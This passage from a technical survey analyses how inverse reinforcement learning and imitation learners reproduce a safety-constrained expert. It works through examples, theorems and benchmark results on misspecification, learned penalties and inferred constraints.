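The table adds the loss, which is the shortfall on the expert's own objective, and the results with the limits lifted. Occupancy error is measured as before.

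| Learner and features | Occupancy error, original limits | Loss, original limits | Occupancy error, limits lifted | Loss, limits lifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained, boundary | $9.6\times10^{-9}$ | $5.3\times10^{-15}$ | $1.3\times10^{-7}$ | $9.2\times10^{-14}$ |
| Constrained, all cells | $1.7\times10^{-6}$ | $2.1\times10^{-10}$ | 0.021 | 0.0017 |
| Unconstrained, boundary | 0.095 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
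| Unconstrained, all cells | 0.0093 | 0.010 | 0.28 | 0.59 |

Under the original limits, the unconstrained learner does about ten times worse with the boundary features than with all cells because of the missing penalties. When the limits are lifted, using all cells no longer helps it, because its learned reward has the constraint built in.

The figures under the original limits understate the unconstrained learner's problem because each learned reward was re-optimised with those limits imposed, as in the third row of the two-state table. The resulting policies therefore cannot violate the limits. Imposing them halves the error in the two-state example. By the argument above, an unconstrained learner that fits the boundary features exactly must exceed at least one limit when it runs without the constraint, but the experiment does not measure by how much.

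The run with limited weights mentioned earlier used sampled demonstrations instead of the exact occupancy measure. The number of trajectories ranged from 10 to 10,000, each with 10,000 steps, and there were ten repetitions for each number. The learners had features for all cells. One version limited the sum of the absolute weights to at most 1, and another limited the length of the weight vector to at most $1/\sqrt2$. As Theorem 5.1 predicts, the constrained learner's policy error fell towards zero with more data. The theorem's guarantee is much weaker than this result. For 36 features, 10,000 trajectories and $\delta=0.05$, it guarantees a policy error of at most 0.55.

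Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour attribute the unconstrained learner's large error in this run to the limited class, which they say excludes every reward that explains the expert. They did not test this explanation. Repeating the run with a larger allowance would test it, because if they are right, the error should then fall towards zero for the unconstrained learner too.

### When the demonstrator is imperfect

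Two papers from 2026 bound the error when demonstrations do not come from an optimal expert. Their assumptions mostly prevent these bounds from applying to a constrained expert, even though such an expert is suboptimal for its own reward among all policies.

Villin and colleagues assume that the demonstrator follows the entropy-regularised optimal policy for a weight vector $\tilde\theta$ that is close to the true vector $\theta_E$ and in the same class. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$ be the demonstrator's largest loss from using $\tilde\theta$ instead of $\theta_E$ under any of the available transition laws. The learner's suboptimality under the true reward is then, up to constants, the usual sampling error plus $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$, which more demonstrations do not remove.

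This result resembles the one for $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$, but the two terms measure different errors. In the setting of Villin and colleagues, some reward in the class explains the demonstrator's behaviour, so the learner can reproduce it and the approximation error is zero. The remaining error is the demonstrator's own mistake. In the two-state example, the expert makes no mistake, and the error arises because the learner cannot represent the expert's behaviour.

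Their bound could still apply to a constrained expert if the corrected reward belonged to the class and served as $\tilde\theta$, but the corrected reward would have to be very close to the expert's reward. The allowed distance, measured in the directions that demonstrations can identify, is $1/(\eta B_\phi H(H+1))$, where $\eta$ corresponds to $1/\beta$, $B_\phi$ is the largest length of a feature vector and $H$ is the number of steps. With $\eta=B_\phi=1$ and ten steps, this distance is $1/110$, whereas the penalty in the two-state example is 2. The same $\tilde\theta$ also has to explain the demonstrator under all transition laws, but the multiplier generally changes with the transition law.

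The assumption is better suited to a demonstrator whose randomness differs from what the learner supposes. If the demonstrator's true inverse temperature is $\eta_E$ instead of $\eta$, it behaves as if its weights were $(\eta_E/\eta)\,\theta_E$. The term $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$ then grows only with the square of $\eta_E/\eta-1$, so doubling a small mismatch quadruples the bound on the resulting policy error.

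*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* drops the entropy bonus and the restricted reward class. It admits any non-negative reward whose entries sum to one. It allows several demonstrators, each with a declared upper bound $\epsilon_k$ on its suboptimality. The method keeps every reward under which each demonstrator's suboptimality is within its declared bound. The main assumption is that these bounds are high enough to keep every reward one hopes to recover.

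The paper measures the error by how suboptimal the truly optimal policy can be under the rewards that remain. One theorem bounds this by

$$\min\big\{\lVert d-d^*\rVert_1+\epsilon\big\},$$

where $d^*$ is the optimal occupancy measure and the minimum runs over all weighted averages $(d,\epsilon)$ of the demonstrators' occupancy measures and declared levels. The bound is therefore small if some mixture of demonstrators is close to optimal and their declared levels are low. Another theorem does not need a nearly optimal mixture. It requires that, for every reward that makes the optimal policy look worse than some tolerance, at least one demonstrator's declared level is tight enough to exclude that reward.

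The paper also constructs datasets for which the first of these bounds is arbitrarily small, while a maximum-entropy learner's error stays above a fixed constant. That learner also receives the declared levels, but uses them only to set how random each demonstrator is in its model.

Safety constraints fit this framework formally. In the two-state example without the entropy bonus, scaling the expert's reward to $1/2$ for action 2 in each state makes the entries add up to one. The expert takes action 2 half the time in state 1 and always in state 2, so it earns 0.375, while the best policy overall earns 0.5. The smallest declared level that keeps the expert's reward in the set is the difference, 0.125.

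But the optimal policy in the bounds always takes action 2 in both states. The method treats the expert's restraint in state 1 as a lack of skill, and the better it works, the closer the learned reward comes to favouring the behaviour that the constraint forbids.

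## What happens when the learner cannot execute the expert's policy

So far, the learner could execute the optimal policy for any reward it learned. If the expert's policy lies outside the learner's policy class, the learner can't match the expert even with the right reward. It must use a different policy, which may earn less reward than the expert's or violate the safety constraint.

### A signal the learner cannot see

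*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that human drivers and autonomous vehicles perceive different things, and uses hand gestures at intersections as an example. Suppose a police officer signals drivers to wait at one intersection in ten. The expert waits at those intersections and drives on at the others. Driving on earns a reward of 1. Driving on against the signal also has a cost of 1, and the average cost can be at most 0.01.

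The learner cannot see the signal, so it can only choose one probability $p$ of driving on, which applies at every junction. Its return is $p$ and its cost is $0.1p$. If it copies how often the expert drives on, $p$ is 0.9. Minimising the distance between the two occupancy measures gives an even less safe policy. The summed difference is

$$0.9\times2(1-p)+0.1\times2p=1.8-1.6p,$$

which is smallest at $p=1$, so the policy closest to the careful expert ignores every signal.

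| Policy | Probability of driving on | Return | Cost (limit 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1 without a signal, 0 with one | 0.90 | 0 |
| Copy of the expert's action frequencies | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Closest occupancy measure | 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Best policy within the limit | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Penalizing the learner for driving on can lower $p$, but it lowers it at every junction, because the learner can't tell them apart. A learner given the constraint can stay within the limit only by waiting at nine junctions out of ten, and it would need a better sensor to drive like the expert.

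The same problem arises for a learner that cannot randomise. In the earlier example with a cap of three quarters, a controller that always picks the same action in a given state either exceeds the cap or never takes the capped action.

Learners also have physical limits. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues mention humanoid robots, whose bodies differ from those of the people they imitate, and robots whose parts wear out or vary from unit to unit. They describe another learner that can reach the expert's speed but avoids obstacles less well at that speed. It would be safer if it copied the expert's speed less closely.

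### How a small misfit grows

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues attribute the performance gap between expert and learner to three sources. Optimisation error comes from searching the policy class imperfectly, finite-sample error from having too few demonstrations, and misspecification error from the expert's policy being outside the class. Misspecification error depends only on the expert and the policy class, so neither more computation nor a better algorithm can remove it. It is the policy-class equivalent of a reward class's approximation error.

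Behavioural cloning can turn a small misspecification error into a large loss. Suppose a task has $H$ steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each, and the learner makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step while it is in states the expert visits. A mistake at step $h$ may take it to states that are absent from the demonstrations, where it can lose up to 1 in that step and in every later one. The expected loss is therefore at most

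$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\varepsilon\,(H-h+1)=\frac{\varepsilon H(H+1)}{2}.$$

With 100 steps and one mistake per thousand, this is 5.05. If the learner could recover from each mistake, so that it added only 1 to the loss, the loss would be 0.1. The previous section's example of a driver who leaves the lane and cannot return is a discounted version of the same problem.

DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, addresses this by letting the learner act while the expert labels the states the learner reaches. The loss then grows as $\mu\varepsilon H$, where $\mu$ is small if the expert can easily recover from a wrong action. If recovery is impossible, $\mu$ may be as large as $H$, and the advantage disappears.

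However, the length of the task does not fully explain why interaction helps. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 result by Foster, Block and Misra that cloning by maximum likelihood needs no more data in the worst case than methods like DAgger if the policy class contains the expert. In that case, more demonstrations drive $\varepsilon$ towards zero. If the class does not contain the expert, $\varepsilon$ cannot fall below some positive value, and $H^2$ still multiplies it.

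A learner that cannot execute the expert's policy has to make some mistakes. By interacting with the environment, it can find out which ones have serious consequences, but only by making them, so for a safety-critical task the interaction usually has to take place in a simulator.

### Why querying the expert may not be enough

Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, calls the search for the best policy in a class agnostic if the class need not contain an optimal policy. In supervised learning, this search needs no special method because choosing the predictor with the fewest errors on the sample is close to optimal whenever the class is learnable. For sequential tasks, Li proves that the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the horizon, even when a standard measure of how widely the policies spread over the states stays constant.

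Demonstrations reduce part of this difficulty. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues propose a method called STILE, which assumes that the learner knows the transition law. It looks for the policy in the class whose occupancy measure is closest to the expert's, using test functions that distinguish pairs of policies. With $N$ demonstrated state-action pairs and a finite class $\Pi$, the loss in discounted return is at most

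$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma}\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\lVert\mu^\pi-\mu_E\rVert_1+\tilde O\Big(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\Pi|+\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}\Big)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The first term is the misspecification error, and the other disappears with more data. The number of demonstrations needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies. However, the method compares every pair of policies, which for a million policies means half a trillion comparisons.

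If the learner doesn't know the transition law, it has to interact with the environment, which may be inefficient even if it can query the expert. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues restate a lower bound that Jia, Li and colleagues published in 2024. For any horizon $H$ and any number $C$ up to $2^H$ (over a billion when $H = 30$), there are tasks and a class of $C$ policies that excludes the expert's, for which finding a policy within $1/4$ of the optimum takes on the order of $C$ queries to a simulator or the expert.

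The lower bound holds even when the learner observes the true reward and the expert reports the exact value $Q^{\pi_E}(s,a)$ of any action. This value is the expected return if the expert takes over after the action, so it may be useless to a learner that cannot act as the expert would from then on. The bound describes the worst case over environments with about $2^H$ states and no exploitable structure, so efficient learning requires some further assumption.

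### Practising from states the learner can reach

The condition that Espinosa-Dice and colleagues propose compares the best improvement available at the expert's states with the best improvement the policy class allows. Let the advantage $A_r^\pi(s,a)$ be the extra return under reward $r$ from taking $a$ in $s$ before following $\pi$. The reward-agnostic policy completeness error is

$$\varepsilon_\Pi=\max_{\pi\in\Pi,\,r\in\mathcal R}\Big\{\mathbb E_{s\sim\mu_E}\big[\max_a A_r^\pi(s,a)\big]-\max_{\pi'\in\Pi}\mathbb E_{s\sim\mu_E,\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_r^\pi(s,a)\big]\Big\}.$$

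In the junction example, with a single step and all rewards between 0 and 1 allowed, a direct calculation gives $\varepsilon_\Pi=0.1$. The worst reward function rewards driving on when there is no signal and waiting when there is one. The learner's best response is to drive on every time, which is wrong at one junction in ten.

The GUITAR algorithm alternates between adjusting the reward to distinguish the expert from the learner's policies so far and improving the policy under the new reward. To improve the policy, it works backwards from the last step. At each step, it places the learner in a state from a chosen collection and selects the policy that does best given the policies already selected for later steps. The learner therefore doesn't have to find these states by exploration.

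With unlimited demonstrations and the expert's states as the collection, the average of the policies from $n$ rounds satisfies

$$V^{\pi_E}-V^{\bar\pi}\le H\varepsilon_\Pi+H^2\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}+H\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal R|}{n}},$$

where $V$ is the undiscounted return and $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ the error of each policy update. For example, with $H=100$, $\varepsilon_\Pi=0.05$, $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}=0.0001$, a thousand rewards and 10,000 rounds, the terms are 5, 1 and 2.6. The learner loses at most 8.6 out of a possible 100.

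Misspecification contributes a term that is linear in the horizon $H$ instead of quadratic. But returns lie between 0 and $H$, so the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon_\Pi$ is below 1. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues count any constant $\varepsilon_\Pi$ as approximate completeness, although a value of 1 already allows the learner to lose the entire return. Many safety constraints exist because some mistakes are irreversible, but the condition ignores whether anyone can recover from a mistake, as Espinosa-Dice and colleagues acknowledge with the example of a cliff.

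The expert's states are not always the best place to practise, because the learner may be unable to reach them. A robot that can finish a backflip from the halfway point gains little from practising there if it can never get that high. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore also let the learner practise from states in other data, such as recordings of a less skilled robot with the same body. They prove that this helps if the added data cover the states visited by the best policy the learner can execute.

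GUITAR was tested on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. When a barrier blocked the expert's route and the learner had to find another, GUITAR was the only interactive method that solved the maze over ten random seeds. When a time limit kept the learner from reaching the second half of the maze, GUITAR learned faster over five seeds than a method that starts from the expert's states. It also learned faster than conventional inverse reinforcement learning when the learner's limbs and joints differed from the expert's.

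In these main experiments, the additional states came from the best policy the learner could execute, which is normally unknown. The results therefore show how useful good starting states are, but not how easy they are to obtain.

### Asking the expert about the learner's own choices

Two papers from 2026 examine when it helps to consult the expert during training. Zhang and colleagues study language models that learn from a stronger expert model. In offline training, the student imitates a fixed set of the expert's responses. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own responses and the expert assigns them probabilities. The theory treats each complete response as one action, so errors cannot accumulate over steps.

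Their Theorem 1 shows that offline imitation can still fail. Suppose there are three possible responses to each prompt. The expert nearly always gives a correct response that the student cannot produce. Of the other two, one is correct, and the expert gives it with probability $1/C$. For any offline method with $N$ demonstrations, the expected loss in the worst case is at least of order

$$\min\Big\{1,\frac{C\log|\Pi|}{N}\Big\}.$$

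With $C=1{,}000$, even a thousand demonstrations for one prompt have a 37 percent chance of not including the response the student needs. A student that can query the expert only has to try both responses and compare their probabilities, $1/1000$ and 0. Demonstrations could fail in the same way for a learner imitating a driver, if the expert almost never brakes for obstacles and instead swerves around them in a way the learner's car cannot.

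Querying works only if the expert assigns higher probability to responses that are better for the student. Zhang and colleagues write the expert's score for a response as $\alpha$ times the true reward plus a remainder for other preferences. If the student is within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable score, its true reward is at most $(\varepsilon+\delta)/\alpha$ below that of a reference policy in its class, where $\delta$ bounds how much higher the remainder can be for such a student than for that policy.

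In one example, actions are points in a plane, and the reward is 1 in the upper half and 0 in the lower half. The expert's actions scatter around $(-2,2)$. A learner that can only move its mean action vertically settles at $(0,2)$ and gets an average reward of 0.977. A learner that can only move its mean along the diagonal $y=x$ settles at $(0,0)$ and gets 0.5. If the upper half contains the safe actions, the second learner is unsafe half the time, even though it is as close to the expert as it can get.

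In the main test of this condition, a student model with 1.5 billion parameters learned from two different experts with 7 billion each. On the mathematics competitions AIME 2024 and 2025, its score rose from 25.0 to 32.8 percent with one expert and to 27.1 percent with the other. The estimated bound on the loss was smaller for the better teacher, as the theory predicts. The evidence is limited because the test covered only two teachers, and the estimate requires the true reward. In a separate experiment, the expert was the student's own base model after reinforcement learning, so the student could represent it. The student matched the expert through offline training, and distillation brought no further gain.

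Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, study tasks with many steps in which the learner can ask what the expert would do in the states it reaches, but never observes a reward. The difference in return between expert and learner is

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{s\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_a\big(\pi_E(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big)\,Q^{\pi_E}_h(s,a)\Big].$$

The learner can therefore choose a different action from the expert without losing return, if both actions have the same value. Their algorithm, OVI, chooses the policy one step at a time. At each step, it visits the states that the earlier steps lead to, queries the expert's actions there, and finds a policy that does nearly as well as the expert under every value function in a given class. Theorem 3.1 guarantees a return close to the expert's if that class contains $Q^{\pi_E}$, even if the learner has no policy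 class that contains the expert. The number of queries grows with the logarithm of the number of value functions in the class.

This assumption is too weak if the learner cannot query the expert. Viano and colleagues construct tasks with two steps, $X$ states and only two candidate value functions. For these tasks, any offline method needs on the order of $X/\varepsilon$ demonstrations to come within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's return. They prove a similar bound for a learner that can query the expert and knows the reward exactly, but does not know the transition law and so cannot tell which actions lead to good states.

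The experiments used four standard control tasks, with 50 seeds per setting. The expert was a neural network with 64 units per layer, and the learners had between 2 and 64. Cloning and DAgger did well with 64 units per layer but got worse as the learner's network shrank. OVI did best at all sizes and still performed well with two units per layer.

### The expert's return without the expert's safety

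These guarantees bound the loss of return but do not by themselves bound constraint violations. In the junction example, the learner that copies the expert's action frequencies matches the expert's return of 0.90, but its cost is 0.09, nine times the limit.

OVI's guarantee also holds here. The value of driving on is 1 whether or not there is a signal, so even a learner that can't see the signal can represent the expert's value function. But it has to drive on at nearly nine junctions out of ten to come close to the expert's return. In another experiment, Viano and colleagues found that OVI matched the expert's return while its trajectories remained as different from the expert's as before. Not having to match the expert's trajectories makes learning easier, but whether the learner satisfies the constraint may depend on those differences.

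Adding the reward $1-c$ to the reward class, where $c$ is the cost, extends the guarantee for GUITAR to safety. The bound on lost return then also limits how far the learner's cost exceeds the expert's, but this limit may be too loose. For example, if the reward class contains the reward for driving on and $1-c$, the learner minimises the larger of two gaps, $0.9-p$ in return and $0.1p$ in cost. The gaps are equal at $p\approx0.82$, where the cost is 0.082, eight times what is allowed.

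STILE compares whole occupancy measures, so its guarantee also covers the cost. But the closest policy in the junction example is 0.2 away from the expert, so with the factor of three, the bound on the excess cost is 0.6 even with unlimited data. The cost can't exceed 0.1 in any case. When the learner cannot execute the expert's policy, it needs a constraint on its own policy, here $p\le0.1$, in addition to a measure of how well it imitates.

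### When only the learner is constrained

Sometimes the learner has to obey a rule that did not apply to the expert. It should then aim for the highest-return policy it can execute without breaking the rule. It should not try to match the expert, because the expert may break the rule regularly.

A learner that copies the expert wherever the rule allows can still choose badly. Suppose a driver turns left and crosses a bridge to earn a reward of 10, while turning right would earn 8. The learner is a lorry that is too heavy for the bridge, and the detour after a left turn earns only 3. If it copies the driver's left turn, it earns 3 instead of 8. To choose correctly, it has to take the bridge's weight limit into account at the junction, where both turns are still allowed.

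Kalweit, Werling and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints*, do this by first inferring a reward from the unconstrained demonstrations. They then compute the value of each action on the assumption that the learner will take only permitted actions afterwards:

$$Q^{\mathcal C}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'\in S_{\mathcal C}(s')}Q^{\mathcal C}(s',a')\Big],$$

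where $S_{\mathcal C}(s')$ is the set of permitted actions in the next state. With $\gamma=1$, the left turn is worth 3 to the lorry and the right turn 8. Because the expert was unconstrained, the inferred reward does not have someone else's limit built into it.

A 2020 test of the method used a simulated three-lane motorway. The expert drove without a keep-right rule, while the learner had to keep right whenever there was a gap of at least 20 seconds. Over five training runs, each tested in 260 traffic scenarios, the learner never broke the rule and was only slightly slower than the expert. The method prevents violations by removing forbidden actions, so it needs a rule that can be checked for each action and at least one permitted action in every state. It does not handle a limit on average cost. Separate controllers prevented collisions, so the test does not show that the learned policy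 could avoid them.

Tschiatschek and colleagues studied learners with their own preferences and constraints in *Learner-Aware Teaching* (2019). According to Kalweit and colleagues, that approach needs a known transition law and a linear reward. The 2025 maze with a barrier poses a similar problem, with a physical obstacle instead of a rule. The learner in that maze did best when it practised from states on a route it could take.

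## Choosing between a learned penalty, a known constraint and a learned constraint

If the cost and its limit are known, the safest choice is to impose them and learn only the reward, because any reward that makes the expert optimal without the constraint also makes it optimal with the constraint. If the constraint is unknown, one can either learn a penalty that makes the expert optimal without a constraint or infer the constraint. A penalty is simpler to learn and needs less data, but its size depends on the task. An inferred constraint can apply to several tasks, but learning one requires either known rewards or safe demonstrations from many tasks.

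### Learning a penalty

The operator of a power network may want a controller that outperforms the present one and still follows the staff's unwritten safety rules. In 2024, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied this case, in which the task reward $r$ is known and only the safety part is missing. Earlier methods solved three nested problems:

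$$\max_{c\in\mathcal C}\ \max_{\lambda\ge0}\ \min_{\mu\in\mathcal M}\ \langle r-\lambda c,\ \mu_E-\mu\rangle.$$

The innermost problem finds the best policy for the penalised reward, the middle one sets the price $\lambda$, and the outermost one chooses a cost from the class $\mathcal C$. Theorem 4.1 states that the middle problem is redundant if $\mathcal C$ is a convex cone, so that it contains $\lambda c$ whenever it contains $c$ and $\lambda\ge0$. What remains is

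$$\max_{c\in\mathcal C}\ \min_{\mu\in\mathcal M}\ \langle r-c,\ \mu_E-\mu\rangle.$$

Setting $\lambda=1$ in the first problem gives the second, so the first maximum is at least as large. Conversely, any product $\lambda c$ that solves the first problem is in $\mathcal C$ and can be chosen in the second, so the two maxima are equal.

Apart from the sign, the reduced problem has the same formula as the unconstrained learner's, with the reward class $\{r-c\}$. The realizability condition behind the span test therefore applies here too, so the penalty class must contain the cost times its Lagrange multiplier, up to shaping. Because $r$ is known, the fit now regresses $\log\pi_E$ on $r$ with a non-negative coefficient, on the penalty features, and on the shaping columns. The coefficient of $r$ estimates $1/\beta$.

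According to the theorem, an algorithm that chooses the policy before the reward also solves the same problem if the penalties are linear and their weights are unlimited. Exchanging the order requires the set of achievable feature averages to be convex. The published proof takes this set to be the product of the individual features' ranges, which is generally too large. The conclusion still holds if the learner can use every policy, because the set is then a linear image of the polytope $\mathcal M$ and therefore convex.

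The theorem compares two ways of learning a penalty, and neither imposes a constraint on the policy. An unregularised expert that must randomise is as hard to reproduce with two levels as with three, unless the algorithm averages the policies it produces across iterations.

In practice, the method alternates between two steps. It trains the policy on $r-\hat c$, where $\hat c$ is the current penalty. It then raises $\hat c$ where the learner goes more often than the expert and lowers it where the expert goes more often.

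#### Penalties that cannot grow

Many earlier methods represent the cost by a classifier whose output lies between 0 and 1. This bound does no harm when there is a separate multiplier $\lambda$, which can supply the missing scale. Without $\lambda$, the class of penalties is no longer a cone, so the penalty may be too small.

In the earlier example with two equally frequent states, the expert's reward for action 2 is 2, a cap of one half applies in state 1, and the necessary penalty there is 2. If the penalty cannot exceed 1, action 2 has a net reward of 1 in that state, and the learner takes it with probability $e/(1+e)\approx0.73$, which is 46 percent above the cap.

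Clipping a neural network's output has the same defect, but with a higher limit. Hugessen and colleagues clip the penalty to between 0 and 20 in their basic version and rescale the rewards so that a larger penalty should rarely be necessary. Without rescaling, a one-off penalty of 20 would not deter the single forbidden action in the earlier example, which was worth 99 in later reward. Clipping also removes the gradient outside the range, so training may be unable to move a clipped output back into it.

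Their alternative leaves the output unbounded above and adds a charge for the squared penalty on the expert's own state-action pairs. This suits hard constraints, because an expert who never incurs a cost should never incur a penalty. It suits soft constraints less well. In the two-state example, the expert takes the capped action half the time, so the charge pulls down the very penalty that should reproduce the cap. With their coefficient of 0.1, the penalty $w$ in state 1 satisfies

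$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(2-w)}}=0.5+0.1\,w,$$

which gives $w\approx1.42$ instead of 2. The learner then takes the capped action with probability 0.64.

#### The benchmark evidence

Hugessen and colleagues tested the reduction on five simulated robots, whose constraints mostly forbid a range of positions. They compared it mainly with MECL, a maximum-entropy method that keeps the separate multiplier. They trained each method for five million steps with five random seeds. They measured the return up to the first violation and the share of episodes with any violation, and summarised each measure with four statistics.

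The basic version had a significantly lower violation rate than MECL on three of the four statistics. Its returns were generally higher, but not always significantly. The full version adds the squared charge, separate value estimates for reward and penalty, and periodic resets of part of the network. It had significantly higher returns on all four statistics and a significantly lower violation rate on three. Most of the gain over the basic version came from replacing clipping with the squared charge. Separate value estimates and resets helped only when used together.

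On one robot, they also replaced 20, 50 or 80 percent of the demonstrations with unsafe ones. The full version and MECL both kept violations near zero. The full version's advantage in return was significant only when 20 percent were replaced.

These results make it hard to argue that good performance requires a separate multiplier, but they do not isolate the multiplier's effect. The two methods used different reinforcement learning algorithms, and when Hugessen and colleagues tried to run the multiplier method with their own algorithm, none of the six settings they tried worked consistently well. Results also varied widely between seeds. In two of the five environments, the confidence intervals of the new methods and MECL overlapped on both measures. The benchmark mostly used hard constraints, so it provides little evidence about an expert who uses up a positive allowance.

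### Imposing a known constraint

A known constraint requires more from the user, who must supply both the cost function and the limit. The reward class then only has to contain a reward under which the expert is optimal among the policies that satisfy the constraint.

The advantage is largest when the reward class is small. In the two-state example, an unconstrained learner needs a second feature for the capped action, which also increases the amount of data that the theory requires. The expert's reward has a weight of 2, whereas the corrected reward has weights of 2 and $-2$, whose absolute values add up to 4. Rescaling the features so that the weights fit the allowance of 1 in Theorem 5.1 of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour gives $R=4$ instead of $R=2$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the required number of trajectories rises from the earlier 47,218 to

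$$\frac{32\times4^2}{0.01}\log\frac{4}{0.05}\approx224{,}360.$$

Most of the difference comes from the larger weights. The additional feature enters only through the logarithm.

Setting the wrong cap distorts the learned reward as well as the behaviour in the constrained state. Suppose the user sets the cap in state 1 at 0.6 instead of 0.5. The learner still has to match the expert's average frequency of action 2, which is 0.690. It takes action 2 with probability 0.6 in state 1, so its probability in state 2 must be 0.78, compared with the expert's 0.88. The learned weight falls from 2 to 1.27. If the user sets the cap at 0.4, the probability in state 2 rises to 0.98 and the weight to 3.93.

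A limit that is too tight can be detected before training, because the expert's measured cost exceeds it. A limit that is too loose is harder to detect, because the expert's cost would also lie below a correct limit if the constraint were inactive. If the learner matches the expert's features but incurs more cost than the expert, that is a sign that the limit is too loose.

### Learning a constraint from known rewards

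When the rewards are known but the cost is not, the method in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* searches for a cost that forbids profitable behaviour the expert avoided. It solves the same three-level problem as above, but uses constrained reinforcement learning in the inner loop:

1. Take a candidate cost $c$ and compute the expert's own expected cost under it.
2. Find the policy with the highest return whose expected cost is no higher than the expert's.
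3. Choose the next candidate so that it charges the policies found so far as much more than the expert as possible, with a regularisation term that keeps the candidates from jumping about.
4. After the last round, keep the candidate that does best on validation data.

The user does not have to supply a limit, because the method uses the expert's own cost as the limit. But it assumes that the class of candidate costs contains the true cost $c^*$.

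Theorem 3.1 of the paper guarantees that in at least one round, the learner's return is no lower than the expert's and its true cost exceeds the expert's by at most $\bar\varepsilon T$. $T$ is the number of steps in an episode, and $\bar\varepsilon$ is the average regret, which is how much better the best fixed candidate would have done on average in step 3. This regret approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

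The claim about return follows from step 2, where the expert's policy is always available. For the claim about cost, the learner's cost never exceeds the expert's under the current candidate. If the learner's cost often exceeded the expert's under $c^*$, choosing $c^*$ in every round would have done much better than the candidates that were chosen, so the regret would be large. The argument does not require the expert to be optimal, and the learned cost need not equal $c^*$.

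The theorem does not show in which round the learner is safe, so the method needs validation data to select a policy. Because the bound on cost holds for the average over rounds, a user can instead keep all the policies and draw one at random before each episode, which preserves the guarantee in expectation.

In tests on a simulated four-legged robot, the method recovered a speed limit of 0.75 and the slope of a boundary line. The candidate constraints were linear functions of the relevant quantity, so the class was small and contained the true constraint. When the experts' actions were noisy, the method no longer recovered the constraint exactly, but the learner earned more reward than the experts and was about as safe.

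#### Why several tasks help

With a single task, many cost functions separate the expert from policies that earn more reward, including one that forbids everything the expert did not do. Entropy regularisation makes this worse because the learner then visits every reachable state, so adding a cost to any state the expert avoided always widens the cost difference between learner and expert. A constraint that forbids all these states is safe in the original task but may block every route to a new goal.

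The multi-task version combines demonstrations from $K$ tasks with different known rewards and a shared constraint:

$$\max_{c\in\mathcal C}\ \min_{\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K}\ \max_{\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_K\ge0}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\langle r_k-\lambda_kc,\ \mu_{E,k}-\mu_k\rangle.$$

A constraint is more flexible than a shared penalty because each task has its own multiplier. In the one-state example, if the second action is capped at three quarters and its reward is 2 in one task and 3 in another, both experts take it three quarters of the time. The penalty that reproduces this is $2-\log3\approx0.90$ in the first task and $3-\log3\approx1.90$ in the second. A learner that uses 0.90 in both tasks takes the action 89 percent of the time in the second, while one that uses 1.90 takes it only 52 percent of the time in the first. Lindner and colleagues prove in their Proposition 2 that a shared penalty that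 reproduces the experts may not exist even when all rewards are known.

The multi-task experiment used a maze with ten start-goal combinations. The robot could walk through walls but incurred a cost for doing so. A constraint learned from a single task contained false walls that blocked more than half of the tasks. Neither averaging the constraints from ten single-task runs nor taking their maximum helped. Learning one constraint from all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze, and the learner matched the experts' return and cost within one round.

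The number of tasks needed depends on the goal. Identifying the cost itself up to scale takes, by Lemma 3.2 of the paper, as many different optimal experts as there are state-action pairs, all of whom use up the limit. But the lemma leaves out shaping terms, whose discounted total is the same for every policy, so no set of demonstrations in one environment can separate them from the cost. In a grid of 36 cells with four actions, 108 sufficiently different experts who all use up the limit would identify the cost up to scale and shaping, and more experts would not narrow it down further.

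The requirement is weaker for safety on tasks from a fixed distribution. Theorem 3.5 bounds the expected excess cost on a new task if enough tasks are observed, and the number required grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate costs. The guarantee is an average over tasks, so it allows a large violation in a rare task if the others are safe enough.

### Learning a safe set without knowing rewards

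Lindner and colleagues drop the requirement of known rewards. Their method, CoCoRL, uses the fact that mixtures of safe occupancy measures are safe. It needs demonstrations from several policies that respect the same constraint, and features in which every cost is linear. With finitely many states and actions, the occupancy measure itself can serve as the feature vector. The method then has four steps:

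1. Estimate the average of each feature under each demonstrated policy.
2. Construct the convex hull of these points, the smallest convex set that contains them all.
3. Describe the faces of the hull by linear inequalities, each of which acts as a cost with a limit.
4. Maximise the new task's reward subject to these inequalities.

Every policy inside the hull is safe (Theorem 1), even if the demonstrators were poor at their own tasks. However, the method also rules out some safe policies. In the one-state example, suppose one demonstrator takes the capped action 10 percent of the time and another takes it 75 percent of the time. The method then allows any frequency between the two, but it rules out never taking the action, which would also be safe. With a single demonstrator, the learner can only repeat the demonstrated feature averages.

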